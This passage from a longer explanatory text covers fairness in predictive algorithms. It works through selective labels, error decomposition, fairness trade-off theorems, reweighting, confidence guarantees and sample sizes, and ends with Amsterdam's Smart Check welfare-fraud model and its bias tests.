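Dividing cases by checks reveals the mistake here only because the investigators chose whom to check at random within each group. If they had checked people in group B only after a tip-off and found fraud in 20 of 100, group B would appear to commit fraud at four times the rate of group A, even though the true rates are equal. Neither the number of cases nor the success rate of targeted checks can replace a random sample of each group.

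The smaller the difference in dispute, the larger the sample needed to detect it. If the agency believes 9% of group A and 1% of group B commit fraud, checking about 150 random people in each group would usually reveal a difference that large. Distinguishing 7% from 5% takes more than 2,000 people in each group, and DUO's random samples were too small for that.

An agency need not give up targeted checks altogether. It can assign everyone a known chance of a check, higher where it suspects fraud, and draw lots accordingly. Each case found then counts as 1 divided by that person's chance. In the example, a person in group A has a 9% chance and a person in group B has a 1% chance:

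group A: 45 ÷ 0.09 = 500  group B: 5 ÷ 0.01 = 500

The weighted counts recover the true numbers. *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (2026) proves that if automatic scores influence which cases people audit, an estimate that ignores this influence can remain wrong however many cases they audit. The paper uses this kind of weighting as the correction. But weighting cannot account for people who have no chance of being checked. Once DUO stopped visiting student houses, it could not learn anything about misuse there from its records.

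The bail records behind scores like the PSA have the same problem, because they lack outcomes for detained defendants. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) uses the term "selective labels" for outcomes that exist only because of someone's earlier decision. Releasing detained defendants at random would be hard to justify, so researchers look for variation that already exists. Where courts assign cases to judges more or less at random, outcomes for people released by lenient judges provide some evidence about those whom stricter judges detain, but none about defendants whom every judge would detain.

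### Separating the causes of unequal error

When a model makes more errors in one group, developers need to know whether collecting more cases would help. Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, divide each group's expected error into three parts:

error = noise + model bias + variance

The difference in error between two groups is therefore the difference in noise, plus the difference in model bias, plus the difference in variance. "Bias" has its statistical meaning here. (For yes-or-no predictions the exact formula puts weights on the terms, but the interpretation is similar.)

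| Part | Where it comes from | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| Variance | The model would come out differently with another sample, usually because there are few cases | More cases, especially from the group with high variance |
| Model bias | The type of model cannot fit the pattern in a group, such as a straight line fitted to a curve | A more flexible model |
| Noise | People with identical features have different outcomes | New features that distinguish those people |

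To estimate what more data would achieve, Chen and colleagues trained models on samples of increasing size and fitted a curve to each group's errors:

error with n cases = α × n^(−β) + δ

Part of the gap in error rates between groups shrinks as the training set grows, and the rest would remain even with unlimited data. One test used census records of 32,561 Americans to predict who earned over $50,000 a year, without using sex as a feature. The model missed 44.8% of high-earning women and 38.8% of high-earning men. The gap in these false negative rates fell by 40% as the training set grew from 1,000 to 10,000 people, and the fitted curves suggested that unlimited data would leave a gap of about 4 percentage points. The false positive rates were 11.1% for men and 3.3% for women, and the estimated gap with unlimited data was still about 8 points.

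Adding more people to the training sample would therefore not have closed that second gap. For executives and managers, the model may have lacked information about the job itself. It missed 41.2% of high-earning women in those occupations but only 15.7% of high-earning men. Chen and colleagues suggest that the features explained managers' pay better for men and that dividing the occupation into finer categories might help. Someone who knows how companies pay managers would be better able to choose those categories than someone who knows only the dataset.

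A small group does not always have the most errors. Chen and colleagues also predicted deaths in intensive care from the notes of 25,879 patients at a Boston hospital. White patients made up 70.8% of the data, but Hispanic patients, at 3.4%, had the lowest error. Among cancer patients, error rates ranged from 12% to 30% across ethnic groups. Developers can use such a result to decide where to look for missing information. In preliminary tests, fitting a separate model to each group raised the errors of every group, because each model had fewer cases to learn from.

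In a third test, the model predicting book ratings from the text of reviews was less accurate for books by women. The curves for this test suggested that adding reviews of women's books might eliminate the gap.

The split is limited as a diagnosis because noise is hard to estimate when there are many features, and the method takes the labels and the sampling as given. If investigators have chosen whom to check, collecting more of their records will only produce more precise estimates of the wrong rates. Removing information can also improve an input. *An investigation into the causes of race bias* (2025) found that cropping heart scans to exclude everything around the heart reduced the accuracy gap between Black and white patients, but did not eliminate it.

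### When one group is harder to predict

If developers have used the best possible model and all the features they can get, a difference in noise remains, and they can equalise the groups' errors only by adding errors somewhere. Than (2026), in *No-Free-Fairness*, derives a simple limit from this. Suppose group B is a share p of the population, and m is the lowest error rate that any rule can achieve for it with the available features. For every rule,

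overall error = p × (error in B) + (1 − p) × (error elsewhere)

If the two error rates are equal, the overall error equals them too. Since the error in B cannot be below m, neither can the overall error.

Suppose group B is 20% of the population, and the lowest achievable error rate is 15% in group B and 5% for everyone else. The most accurate rule then has an overall error rate of 0.2 × 15% + 0.8 × 5% = 7%. Making the two groups' error rates equal would raise the overall rate to at least 15%, more than double, without lowering the error rate in group B.

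Than's Theorem 1 extends this to unequal errors. Let r be the error elsewhere divided by the error in B. When r is at most 1,

overall error = (error in B) × (p + (1 − p) × r) ≥ m × r

because p + (1 − p) × r is never smaller than r. With r = 1 this is the limit for equal errors. With r = 1/3, as in the most accurate rule above, it guarantees only that the overall error is at least 5%, when it is actually 7%.

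The theorem is correct, but Than's summary, that "any decision rule is either bad or unfair", is too strong. It treats any difference in error rates as unfair, and m may be so small that equalising them adds few errors. The value of m also depends on the features, so measuring something more informative about group B can lower it. Until someone does, a hospital could equalise errors only by misdiagnosing patients it knows how to diagnose. Chen and colleagues, who had already proved a similar limit, say that randomising predictions to equalise errors is unjustifiable in clinical tasks.

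Theorem 2 is supposed to show that limited data alone create disparity, even with perfect labels and a task for which some rule makes no mistakes. It concerns this ratio:

ratio = (error elsewhere) ÷ (error in B, or c if c is larger)

Here c is a number between 0 and 1 that keeps the ratio from becoming very large when errors in B are rare. Than proves that for every learning method there is a task on which the average ratio is at least 1/4. This bound is compatible with equal treatment, because two groups with equal error rates of at least c have a ratio of 1. A ratio below 1/4 would mean that B had more than four times the error rate of everyone else, or that errors elsewhere were small compared with c.

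The proof shows that the theorem does not compare the groups. It divides the people outside B into at least twice as many types as there are training cases, and sets the right answer for each type by a coin toss. The learner never sees at least half of the types and gets those wrong half the time on average, so its error outside B is at least 1/4. The denominator cannot exceed 1, so the ratio is also at least 1/4. A learner that ignores the data and tosses a coin for everybody has an error of 50% in both groups. If c is no more than 1/2, its ratio is exactly 1, which satisfies the theorem without any disparity.

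The proof establishes something close to Mitchell's argument that a learner cannot generalise without assumptions. In the task that Than constructs, everyone in B has the same right answer, so a sensible method would probably do well on B and badly elsewhere, and could equalise the errors only by making needless mistakes in B. But in this task, unseen people have nothing in common with those in the data. The figure of 1/4 also does not depend on the size of B, so the theorem does not support Than's statement that small groups are harder to learn. The evidence for that comes from experiments such as the one on prostate scans.

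Than also concludes that strict fairness can require exponentially many training cases, while a smaller c allows faster learning. This does not follow either, because for any number of cases, the same construction gives a task with an average overall error of at least (1 − p)/4, whatever the value of c.

### Experts adding the missing cases

When real cases from a small group are hard to obtain, developers sometimes use a program that learns the patterns in existing records and generates artificial ones that resemble them. The program can produce contradictory records, such as an obese patient with a body mass index below 18, which is underweight. Bhattacharya, De Croon and colleagues (2025), in *Explanatory Debiasing*, tested whether healthcare workers could direct the process and correct its mistakes.

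The 35 participants were recruited online and had experience with diabetes patients: 12 were physicians, 12 were nurses and 11 had other roles, including paramedics and medical researchers. They worked on a model that predicted type 2 diabetes from 17 features, using the records of 4,303 patients. Each participant had up to 30 minutes to look for under-represented groups, choose which kinds of patients the program should generate, edit or delete implausible records, and then retrain the model. One measure of success was the representation rate, which is the number of cases in a group divided by the number in the largest group. If a dataset has 500 mild cases and 150 moderate ones, the rate for moderate cases is 0.3.

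Thirty-one participants improved representation, by about 4% on average, and physicians improved it more than the others. The model's accuracy started at 93%, rose for 24 participants by an average of 2.1%, and fell for none. The participants' average was about 1.3% higher than the 93.8% reached by an automated search that only maximised representation. Participants who raised accuracy made more edits to diagnostic measurements, where clinical knowledge matters most, but no more edits overall than the rest. The program did worst when participants asked for many records from a group with few real patients, and some requested over 50,000.

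These gains are weaker evidence about bias than they seem. Adding records to a small group raises its representation rate even if the records are wrong, and overall accuracy can improve without improving for the under-represented patients. The study had no comparison group without medical knowledge, so it cannot show how much of the improvement came from expertise. Artificial cases may also be least reliable where real ones are scarcest. *Algorithmic Bias in AI-Based Diagnostic Models* (2026) mentions evidence that image generators under-represent darker skin and can produce pictures of skin disease that are unreliable for diagnosis.

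The score for data quality, which counted problems such as outliers and redundant records, fell significantly. The data contained fewer outliers after the participants' work, but the features were more strongly correlated, and correlation counted as a defect. Bhattacharya and colleagues argue that the participants had restored real medical relationships that were missing from the original records. One participant described correcting "weird values like a very low BMI, yet very high" blood pressure, because thin patients generally have low blood pressure.

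That may be true of most thin patients, but some do have high blood pressure. If experts edit every such record to fit the usual pattern, the model will learn less about the unusual patients the exercise was meant to represent. The researchers could have tested this by comparing the edited records with those of real thin patients held out of the training data.

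## Fairness requirements built into an algorithm, and what they can guarantee

People found most of the faults described so far by examining an algorithm's target, labels or data. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2019) argues that being able to examine algorithms in this way makes them a potential remedy for human discrimination. An employer who rejects a woman can deny that her sex affected the decision, and may sincerely believe it. In one series of experiments, people were less likely to help a stranger when others were nearby, but insisted afterwards that the others had not influenced them. Nobody can rerun a manager's decision with one fact about the applicant changed, but anyone with access to an algorithm can do this as often as they like, as Sarah Meredith did with the liver score.

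An investigator can also look up the target, features and training data that the designers chose. After those choices, a standard training procedure largely determines the rest. Any gap between groups must then come from one of those choices, from faulty or manipulated training, or from real differences between the groups. Outsiders can check for manipulation by repeating the training and seeing whether the predictions become much more accurate. They can also run the training procedure on invented data in which, say, Black applicants are more productive than white ones. If the resulting algorithm still prefers white applicants, something is probably wrong with the training.

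Kleinberg and colleagues cite an analysis of bail decisions in New York, which found that courts using an algorithm to rank defendants by risk could in principle jail 42% fewer people with no increase in crime. Black and Hispanic people, who made up nine in ten jail inmates, would have benefited most. The 42% figure comes from a simulation that relies on estimates of what detained defendants would have done if released, and assumes that judges would follow the ranking.

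These advantages also depend on records and access. Kleinberg and colleagues want the law to require organisations to keep the training data and every other component for inspection. They warn that without such safeguards, discrimination could become harder to detect than it is now. DUO could not have met the proposed requirement because some of the formulas behind its risk profile are missing. An algorithm may also be left unchanged even when it is easy to change, as the liver score was after the patient group's warning.

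### Techniques for reducing differences between groups

The simplest technique is to leave the protected characteristic out of the inputs, but proxies can still carry the same information, and the omission can create errors. In *Designing Equitable Algorithms*, Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2023) estimated diabetes risk using a US health survey of 18,000 adults, and assumed that screening is worthwhile above a risk of 1.5%. A model that ignored race and ethnicity gave a 30-year-old Asian patient with a body mass index of 21.5 a risk of 1.15%. Close to 2% of Asian patients with that estimate have diabetes, so this patient would miss a useful test. The model gave a 40-year-old white patient with an index of 20.5 a risk of 1.9%, which would lead to an unnecessary test because the true figure for such patients was 1.3%. It would give the wrong recommendation to nearly 14% of Asian patients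 and about 9% of white patients. Including race and ethnicity removed these systematic errors. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues accept that doctors may have other reasons to leave race out, such as not wanting to encourage the belief that races are biologically distinct.

Kleinberg and colleagues give an example from university admissions. Suppose teachers write weaker recommendations for Black students than for equally able white students. A model that includes race can learn that Black students go on to get better grades than their letters suggest, and raise its predictions accordingly. A model without race cannot make this correction. It is uncertain whether US law would allow a university to use the correction.

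Developers can instead reweight the training data, changing how much each past case counts. In the invented fraud data, 50 of the 100 people in group A and 20 of the 100 in group B committed fraud, or 35% overall. A common method sorts cases by group and by whether the person committed fraud. It then weights each case in a category by the number of cases the category would have if fraud were unrelated to group, divided by the number it actually has.

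| | Actual cases | Cases if fraud were unrelated to group | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, fraud | 50 | 35 | 0.70 |
| Group A, innocent | 50 | 65 | 1.30 |
| Group B, fraud | 20 | 35 | 1.75 |
| Group B, innocent | 80 | 65 | 0.81 |

The weighted fraud rate is 35% in both groups, so group membership and its proxies are less useful to a model. The two selection rates usually move closer together, but the weights do not guarantee how close, because other features may still differ between the groups. Reweighting makes sense if the recorded difference comes from biased checking, a risk the city of Amsterdam had reason to worry about when it reweighted the data for its welfare model. If the difference is real, as in this example, the model will tend to overestimate fraud in group B.

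Another option is to add the requirement to the quantity that training minimises:

total = prediction error + λ × (gap between the groups)

The gap can be a difference in false positive rates or in any other measure, and λ sets how much weight it gets. If λ is too small, the gap remains, and if λ is too large, the model loses accuracy for little benefit. A good value is hard to guess. In *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* (2019), Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues predicted students' grades with a model whose average errors for men and women differed by 0.28 grade points. Setting λ to 0.1 reduced this difference only to 0.26, while setting it to 1 reduced it to 0.04.

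Developers can also minimise error while keeping the gap in error rates between groups within a fixed limit. Error rates are awkward to handle in training because they jump whenever a person's score crosses the decision threshold, so some methods limit a smoother quantity instead, such as the covariance between group membership and the score. A model can meet that limit and still have error rates that differ widely between groups.

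Finally, developers can keep the model unchanged and apply a different threshold to each group. This lets them match a chosen rate across groups almost exactly on the data they have. But they need to know everyone's group, and they have to treat people with the same score differently, which US employment law, for example, generally forbids. In the diabetes data, a single threshold of 1.5% would screen 76% of white patients and 93% of Asian patients. Screening about 85% of each group would take thresholds of roughly 1% for white patients and 2.5% for Asian patients. A white patient with a 1.2% risk would then get a test that does more harm than good, while an Asian patient with a 2% risk would miss a useful one.

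### Why the measures conflict

A designer who can equalise any one measure may want to equalise them all. When base rates differ, this is usually impossible, as Chouldechova showed in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017). Take a group of N people with base rate p. It contains p × N true cases, of which the algorithm flags a share equal to the true positive rate (TPR):

correct flags = p × N × TPR

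Precision is the share of flags that are correct, so

wrong flags = correct flags × (1 − precision) / precision

Dividing the wrong flags by the (1 − p) × N people without the condition gives the false positive rate (FPR):

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − precision)/precision × TPR

If two groups have the same precision and the same true positive rate, their false positive rates can differ only because of p/(1 − p), where p is a group's base rate. In the earlier fraud table, both groups had a false positive rate of 20%, but precision was 80% in group A and 50% in group B. Suppose a new score has 80% precision in both groups.

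| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 50% | 20% |
| True positive rate | 80% | 80% |
| Precision | 80% | 80% |
| Innocent people flagged | 10 of 50 | 4 of 80 |
| False positive rate | 20% | 5% |

A flag is now equally likely to be correct in both groups, but an innocent person in group A is four times as likely to be flagged as an innocent person in group B. The designer could keep precision at 80% and lower group A's false positive rate to 5%, but only by lowering its true positive rate to 20%. Investigators would then miss 40 of the 50 people in group A who had committed fraud.

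The formula explains much of a dispute about COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to estimate whether defendants will reoffend. In 2016, journalists at ProPublica examined its use in a Florida county. They found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been rated high-risk. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that high-risk ratings were about equally likely to be correct for both groups. Chouldechova analysed the records of 6,150 defendants and found that both sides' figures were correct.

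In these records, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants were arrested again within two years. If precision and the true positive rate were the same for both groups, these base rates alone would make the false positive rate for Black defendants about 1.6 times the rate for white defendants. COMPAS also had a higher true positive rate for Black defendants, which added to the difference. The base rates may partly reflect whom the police chose to arrest.

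Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a similar result for probability scores in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016). If a score is calibrated within a group, the group's average score equals its base rate p. Let x be the average score of people without the condition and y the average score of people with it. Then

p × y + (1 − p) × x = p, so x = p/(1 − p) × (1 − y)

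Suppose innocent people have the same average score, x, in both groups, and guilty people have the same average score, y, in both groups. Since p/(1 − p) differs between the groups, the equation can hold for both only if x = 0 and y = 1, which means perfect prediction.

The conflict therefore disappears if prediction is perfect or the base rates are equal. For yes-or-no flags, it also disappears if the algorithm never flags anyone wrongly, because precision is then 100% and the false positive rate is zero for both groups, even if the algorithm misses some true cases. COMPAS met none of these conditions, and its AUC was only about 0.7. *What Should We Do when Our Ideas of Fairness Conflict?* (Raghavan, 2024) points out that the theorem, which Raghavan helped prove, applies just as much to human judgement, so replacing COMPAS with a judge's own predictions would not avoid the problem.

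### Choosing between the measures

Designers can accept small differences in several measures instead of requiring any of them to be equal. If two groups had base rates of 22% and 20%, and precision and the true positive rate were 80% for both, the false positive rates would be 5.6% and 5%, a difference few people would object to. But under an approximate version of the theorem, the measures can all be nearly equal only if the base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect, so a small tolerance does not help when the base rates are 50% and 20%.

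Some researchers let the algorithm pass certain cases to a person. If the remaining cases have the same base rate in both groups, the algorithm can in theory satisfy every measure on them. The measures still conflict when the algorithm's and the person's decisions are considered together.

When a designer has to give up one measure, the harm that errors cause is a reason to prefer another. Chouldechova considers a court that gives a longer penalty to everyone with a high-risk rating. For people who would not reoffend,

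difference in average penalty = (long penalty − short penalty) × (difference in false positive rates)

If a fraud flag stops someone's benefits for ten weeks, a false positive rate of 20% in group A means that innocent people there lose two weeks of benefits on average, while a rate of 5% in group B means they lose half a week. Someone who wants to protect innocent people from penalties should compare these rates. If a flag brings help, such as a place on a care programme, missing someone who needs it is usually worse than flagging someone who doesn't, so true positive rates matter more. Some scholars would also change what a prediction leads to, for instance by offering support to high-risk defendants. The fairness measures would still conflict, but a wrong flag would do less harm.

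The legal scholar Deborah Hellman, whose view Raghavan summarises, would compare the ratio of false positives to false negatives. If the ratio differs between groups, the decision-maker may be less concerned about wrongly accusing members of one of them. The ratio can be calculated from numbers of people or from error rates. In the original fraud table, the score flagged one innocent person for every guilty person it missed in group A, but four in group B. The ratio of the error rates, however, is 1 in both groups.

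Sharad Goel and colleagues argue that equal error rates are the wrong aim. One reason is that an error rate depends on people whose scores are far from the threshold. Suppose 80 people who could not have committed fraud join group B, and the score flags none of them. The group's false positive rate falls from 20% (16 of 80) to 10% (16 of 160), although nothing has changed for anyone already in it. They would instead estimate each person's risk as accurately as possible and set the threshold by weighing the costs and benefits of acting. The philosopher Brian Hedden adds that the best possible predictions can produce unequal error rates even when base rates are equal, so he does not regard a difference in error rates as unfair in itself.

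Chohlas-Wood and colleagues show that if doctors screened for diabetes using a single risk threshold of 1.5%, they would miss 1.7% of white patients with diabetes and under 0.1% of Asian patients with it. Lowering the threshold to 0.9% for white patients and raising it to 2.5% for Asian patients would equalize the miss rates at 0.7%. But doctors would then recommend needless tests to some white patients and withhold useful ones from some Asian patients.

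This argument is convincing for diabetes, because laboratory tests show who has the disease and there is enough screening for everyone who would benefit. It is less convincing when resources are scarce. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues simulated a city with $10,000 to spend on rides to court, where Black residents lived farther from the courthouse on average. Spending the money to maximize court appearances produced 730 additional appearances, with about 30% of the rides going to Black residents. Giving Black residents half the rides produced 710. The researchers say there is no single correct choice, and a city could reasonably accept 20 fewer appearances for a more even distribution.

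Risk scores that are accurate on average can also conceal poor design. An employer that records each applicant's high school, but not how well they did there, may have calibrated scores and still rank the best pupils of a disadvantaged school too low. The computer scientist Moritz Hardt and colleagues argue for limiting differences in error rates partly because an employer with unequal rates would then have a reason to collect better information. If the labels are biased, such limits can also make decisions more accurate, though Blum and Stangl's proof of this requires particular assumptions about the bias.

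In *Fair-Enough AI*, Bambauer and Zarsky (2025) would accept an algorithm as fair enough if its developers make such trade-offs deliberately and the law does not require a different priority. They add that developers can sometimes improve both accuracy and equality by collecting more personal data, but that this reduces privacy. Their standard spares developers from criticism for doing poorly on a measure they did not choose. It also lets a company decide how much harm to innocent people is acceptable, although the company has no more authority to decide this than the people it scores.

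### Guarantees with a stated confidence

Whichever measure designers choose, a model that satisfies it on one sample may fail on another. Thomas and colleagues devised a way to control this risk. They had in mind users such as doctors, who can say what result would be unacceptable but may not know how to prevent it when fitting a model. The user sets a limit, such as a difference of at most 5 percentage points in false positive rates, and an acceptable chance of failure, such as 5%. The procedure then has four steps:

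1. Divide the data at random into two parts.
2. Use the first part to choose one candidate model that is accurate and likely to pass the test.
3. On the second part, measure the gap between the groups and add a margin for chance.
4. If the result is within the limit, return the model. Otherwise, return "No Solution Found".

The second part must play no role in choosing the candidate, because otherwise the search would favour models that happened to look fair on those particular people.

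The procedure returns a model that breaks the limit in at most 5% of repeated samples. A model it returns can still have less than a 95% chance of being fair. If every candidate breaks the limit, up to 5% of them can pass the test, and all of those will be unfair. A developer who keeps trying will eventually get a pass by luck. If twenty unfair candidates each have a 5% chance of passing on fresh data, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference* (2025) adapts the method to preparing data for other developers' models, and it stops after one failure for this reason.

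Thomas and colleagues tested their method on records of 43,303 Brazilian students, using scores from nine entrance exams to predict university grades on a scale from 0 to 4. Three standard models, none of which used sex as an input, predicted grades that were too high for men and too low for women. The average errors for men and women differed by 0.27 or 0.28. Models from the new method kept the difference to 0.03 or less, within the limit of 0.05, but their predictions were slightly less accurate overall.

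In another experiment, the researchers predicted which students would average at least 3.0, imposing five definitions of fairness one at a time. Only their algorithms reliably satisfied all five, while two established fairness methods each failed at least one. But the limits were loose. One allowed the false positive rates for men and women to differ by 20 percentage points, which many people would not call fair.

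The method can also expose requirements that contradict each other. Suppose women's average grade is 0.3 higher than men's, and the user wants the average prediction for women to be within 0.05 of the average for men, and the same for the average error. If the average errors are that close, the average prediction must be at least 0.25 higher for women, so no model can meet both limits. With enough data, the procedure will almost always return "No Solution Found".

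That answer is useful only if there is an alternative. Thomas and colleagues suggest keeping the existing way of making decisions, but that method may be more biased than the model that failed, and may never have been tested.

### How many people the test needs

The margin for chance depends on the number of people in the test. Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin that is valid whatever the true rate is. If n people are drawn at random, the chance that the measured rate is wrong by more than t is at most

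2 × e^(−2nt²)

To know the difference between two false positive rates to within 5 points, it is enough to know each rate to within 2.5 points. For 95% confidence in both, each can have a 2.5% chance of error:

2 × e^(−2n × 0.025²) = 0.025, so n = ln(80) ÷ 0.00125 ≈ 3,500

The test therefore needs about 3,500 people without the condition in each group. Half of group A in the fraud example is guilty, so the agency would have to include about 7,000 people from that group.

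Applying the inequality directly to the difference reduces the requirement from 3,500 to about 1,480. A standard approximation based on the normal distribution reduces it to about 490 if both rates are near 20%, but the stated confidence is then only approximate. Thomas and colleagues found a similar contrast in a simulated hiring task. Their method needed around 300,000 applicants to return a model more than half the time with Hoeffding's inequality, and around 10,000 with an approximate test.

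Showing that a difference is below 5 points takes more data than measuring it to within 5 points. If the measured difference is 3 points, the margin of error can be at most 2, which raises the required sample from 3,500 to about 21,900 innocent people per group. For true positive rates, only the true cases count. If 2% of claimants commit fraud, finding 3,500 of them takes a random sample of about 175,000 claimants from each group.

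Small groups rarely have enough people for precise estimates of false positive rates. With 200 innocent people in each of two groups, the margin of error for the difference between their rates is about 21 percentage points. Dividing claimants by sex, five ethnic groups and four age bands gives 40 subgroups. To be 95% confident that all 40 estimated rates are within 2.5 points of the truth, an agency would need about 5,900 innocent people in each subgroup. If the smallest subgroup contained 0.5% of all innocent claimants, a simple random sample would have to include nearly 1.2 million innocent people.

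The agency can reduce that total by sampling more heavily from small subgroups, provided each subgroup has enough people and the agency chooses among them at random. If a subgroup has too few people, the procedure will usually return no model. The agency can get a model by removing that subgroup from the requirement, but the guarantee then no longer covers the people in it.

### What such a guarantee assumes

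The usefulness of a guarantee depends on the measure it limits. The hospital algorithm that ranked patients by cost could have passed a test for equal errors in predicted cost, at any required level of confidence, and still underestimated Black patients' needs. Domain experts are well placed to spot such a mismatch between cost and need, and the method leaves them difficult choices. Thomas and colleagues also used the method to adjust insulin doses for simulated patients without increasing dangerously low blood sugar. They leave practitioners to decide whether spending much less time with high blood sugar would justify slightly more time with mildly low blood sugar.

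The labels in the test data also have to be correct. Suppose a score flags 28 of the 80 innocent people in group B, a false positive rate of 35%, and investigators wrongly conclude that 14 of those 28 committed fraud. The records then list 66 innocent people, 14 of them flagged, so the recorded false positive rate is 21%. If group A's rate is 20% and its labels are correct, the recorded gap is 1 point and the true gap is 15. A larger sample with the same kind of error would leave the recorded gap wrong and make the agency more confident in it.

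The guarantee covers only the groups the user named. Suppose groups A and B each contain 100 innocent men and 100 innocent women, and a score flags them as follows.

| Innocent people flagged | Men | Women | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 30 of 100 | 10 of 100 | 40 of 200 |
| Group B | 10 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 40 of 200 |
| Total | 40 of 200 | 40 of 200 | 80 of 400 |

The false positive rate is 20% for group A, group B, men and women, so the score passes any comparison of A with B or of men with women. Yet men in group A and women in group B are three times as likely as the others to face a wrongful investigation. The requirement can cover this pattern only if someone first suspects it and knows which group each person in the test data belongs to.

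Finally, the people an agency applies the model to must resemble those in the test data. Suppose a score has a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 5% in group B, and the share of people in that group who commit fraud falls from 20% to 10%. Even if both rates stay the same, precision, the share of flags that are correct, drops from 80% to 64%, so a guarantee of equal precision could fail without any change to the model. Thomas and colleagues leave open whether their method could still provide guarantees when future cases differ slightly from past ones.

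## Why a fairness result can fail after deployment

Until a system is in use, its designers cannot be sure that the people it scores will resemble those in the test data. Amsterdam's welfare department had this problem with Smart Check, a model for deciding which welfare applications to investigate. The city began designing the model in 2019, consulted experts and benefit recipients, tested it for bias and corrected much of what it found. When the city tried the corrected model on new applications in 2023, bias reappeared in the opposite direction.

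### What the city wanted

In Amsterdam, a caseworker reads each application and passes suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank statements, summon the applicant or visit their home. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to a city adviser's figures in Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). During an investigation, the applicant may be waiting for money they urgently need. Missing an error also does harm, because anyone overpaid must repay the money. Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) describes the city's aim as keeping people out of debt rather than catching as many fraudsters as possible.

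The model was meant to take over the caseworker's first screening. The city hoped it would be less biased than caseworkers and lead to fewer investigations, with a larger share of them finding a real problem. In one internal document, the city projected savings of €2.4 million a year and up to 125 fewer people facing debt collection.

The developers chose an explainable boosting machine, a readable type of model like the one that showed doctors each feature's effect on pneumonia risk. It scored each application on 15 features, such as whether the applicant had received benefits before, the value of their assets and how many addresses they had on file. The team left out gender and nationality and tried to avoid proxies such as postcodes. Applications that scored above 0.56 went to the enforcement department. According to the city's public description of the system, Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*,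 one employee then checks whether the application merits investigation, another investigates it, and a third makes the decision.

The model learned from 3,400 past investigations. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, which draws on journalists' later analysis of the model with the city's help, describes two weaknesses in these data. First, the labels recorded whether staff had considered a case "investigation worthy", which the city admitted was open to subjective interpretation. Second, more than half of the training cases had this label, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. The training data left out most ordinary applicants because nobody had found them suspicious enough to investigate.

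### Four measures of the first model

The City of Amsterdam's *The Fairness Handbook* (2022), a guide for the city's own developers, advises them to ask which groups a system might harm, and how, before choosing a fairness measure. The Smart Check team reasoned in much the same way. The harm they had in mind was a needless investigation, and they wanted to spread it evenly, so they decided to equalise the share of each group that the model wrongly flagged:

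share wrongly flagged = innocent people flagged ÷ everyone in the group

The denominator of the false positive rate includes only innocent people, meaning those whose applications did not warrant investigation. Lighthouse Reports gives four measures for the first model.

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of the group wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
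| False positive rate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model was harder on non-Dutch applicants by the first three measures, but by the last it was harder on Dutch applicants, whose flags were more often mistaken. The city rejected the last measure on the grounds that it measured the model's efficiency rather than its effect on vulnerable groups.

The city's choice is practical because staff only need to investigate the people the model flags. To calculate a false positive rate, they would also have to find out how many of the others were innocent. But the city's measure allows a good deal of inequality. The figures in the table imply that 47% of the Dutch applications and 60% of the non-Dutch ones merited investigation. If the city had reduced the share of non-Dutch applicants wrongly flagged to 13.7%, matching the Dutch share, the false positive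 rate would still have been 34% for non-Dutch applicants, against 25.9% for Dutch ones. Innocent non-Dutch applicants would have been more likely to be investigated than innocent Dutch ones, even though the model met the city's definition of fairness.

Those implied base rates are also many times higher than the 7% whom caseworkers flagged, so the four figures probably describe a selected set of cases rather than the ordinary flow of applications.

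### The first test and the correction

In May 2022 the city's analysts tested the model on applications from the previous year. Staff reinvestigated the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was about 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than Dutch citizens. It was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

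The city also measured the bias of its caseworkers, which organisations rarely do before they replace a human process. The caseworkers were biased in the opposite direction, being more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and Dutch nationals than non-Dutch nationals.

To correct the model, the developers reweighted the training data by nationality. They gave less weight to non-Western applicants whose cases had merited investigation and more to those whose cases had not, and did the reverse for Western applicants. In testing, the reweighted model wrongly flagged almost the same share of Western and non-Western applicants. The city's internal tests also found it 20% more accurate than caseworkers at identifying applications that needed scrutiny.

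The correction covered only nationality. Men were still more likely than women to be wrongly flagged. The gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants in the share of flags that were wrong grew substantially, as expected given the conflict between fairness measures. Full-time parents already had a higher false positive rate than other applicants, and reweighting widened that gap too. A city spokesperson said the city's bias analysis had not included whether applicants had children.

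Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, had warned officials about such side effects in a letter. He argued that reweighting might reduce bias against people with a migration background as a whole but leave some of them, such as women, worse off. The city could then check that group, but there would always be narrower groups it had not checked.

### Objections from the clients' council

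From autumn 2021 the team presented its plans to the Participation Council, a body of up to 15 benefit recipients and advocates who advised the city on welfare. The City of Amsterdam's account on its research platform lists the council's objections. Members considered it discriminatory to treat a person's year of birth as a sign of possible fraud. They thought the city was processing too much personal data to find a small number of irregular applications, and estimated that about 3% of applications were fraudulent. They also objected to the city using algorithms on its residents without transparency or democratic control. In March 2022 they asked the city to stop the project.

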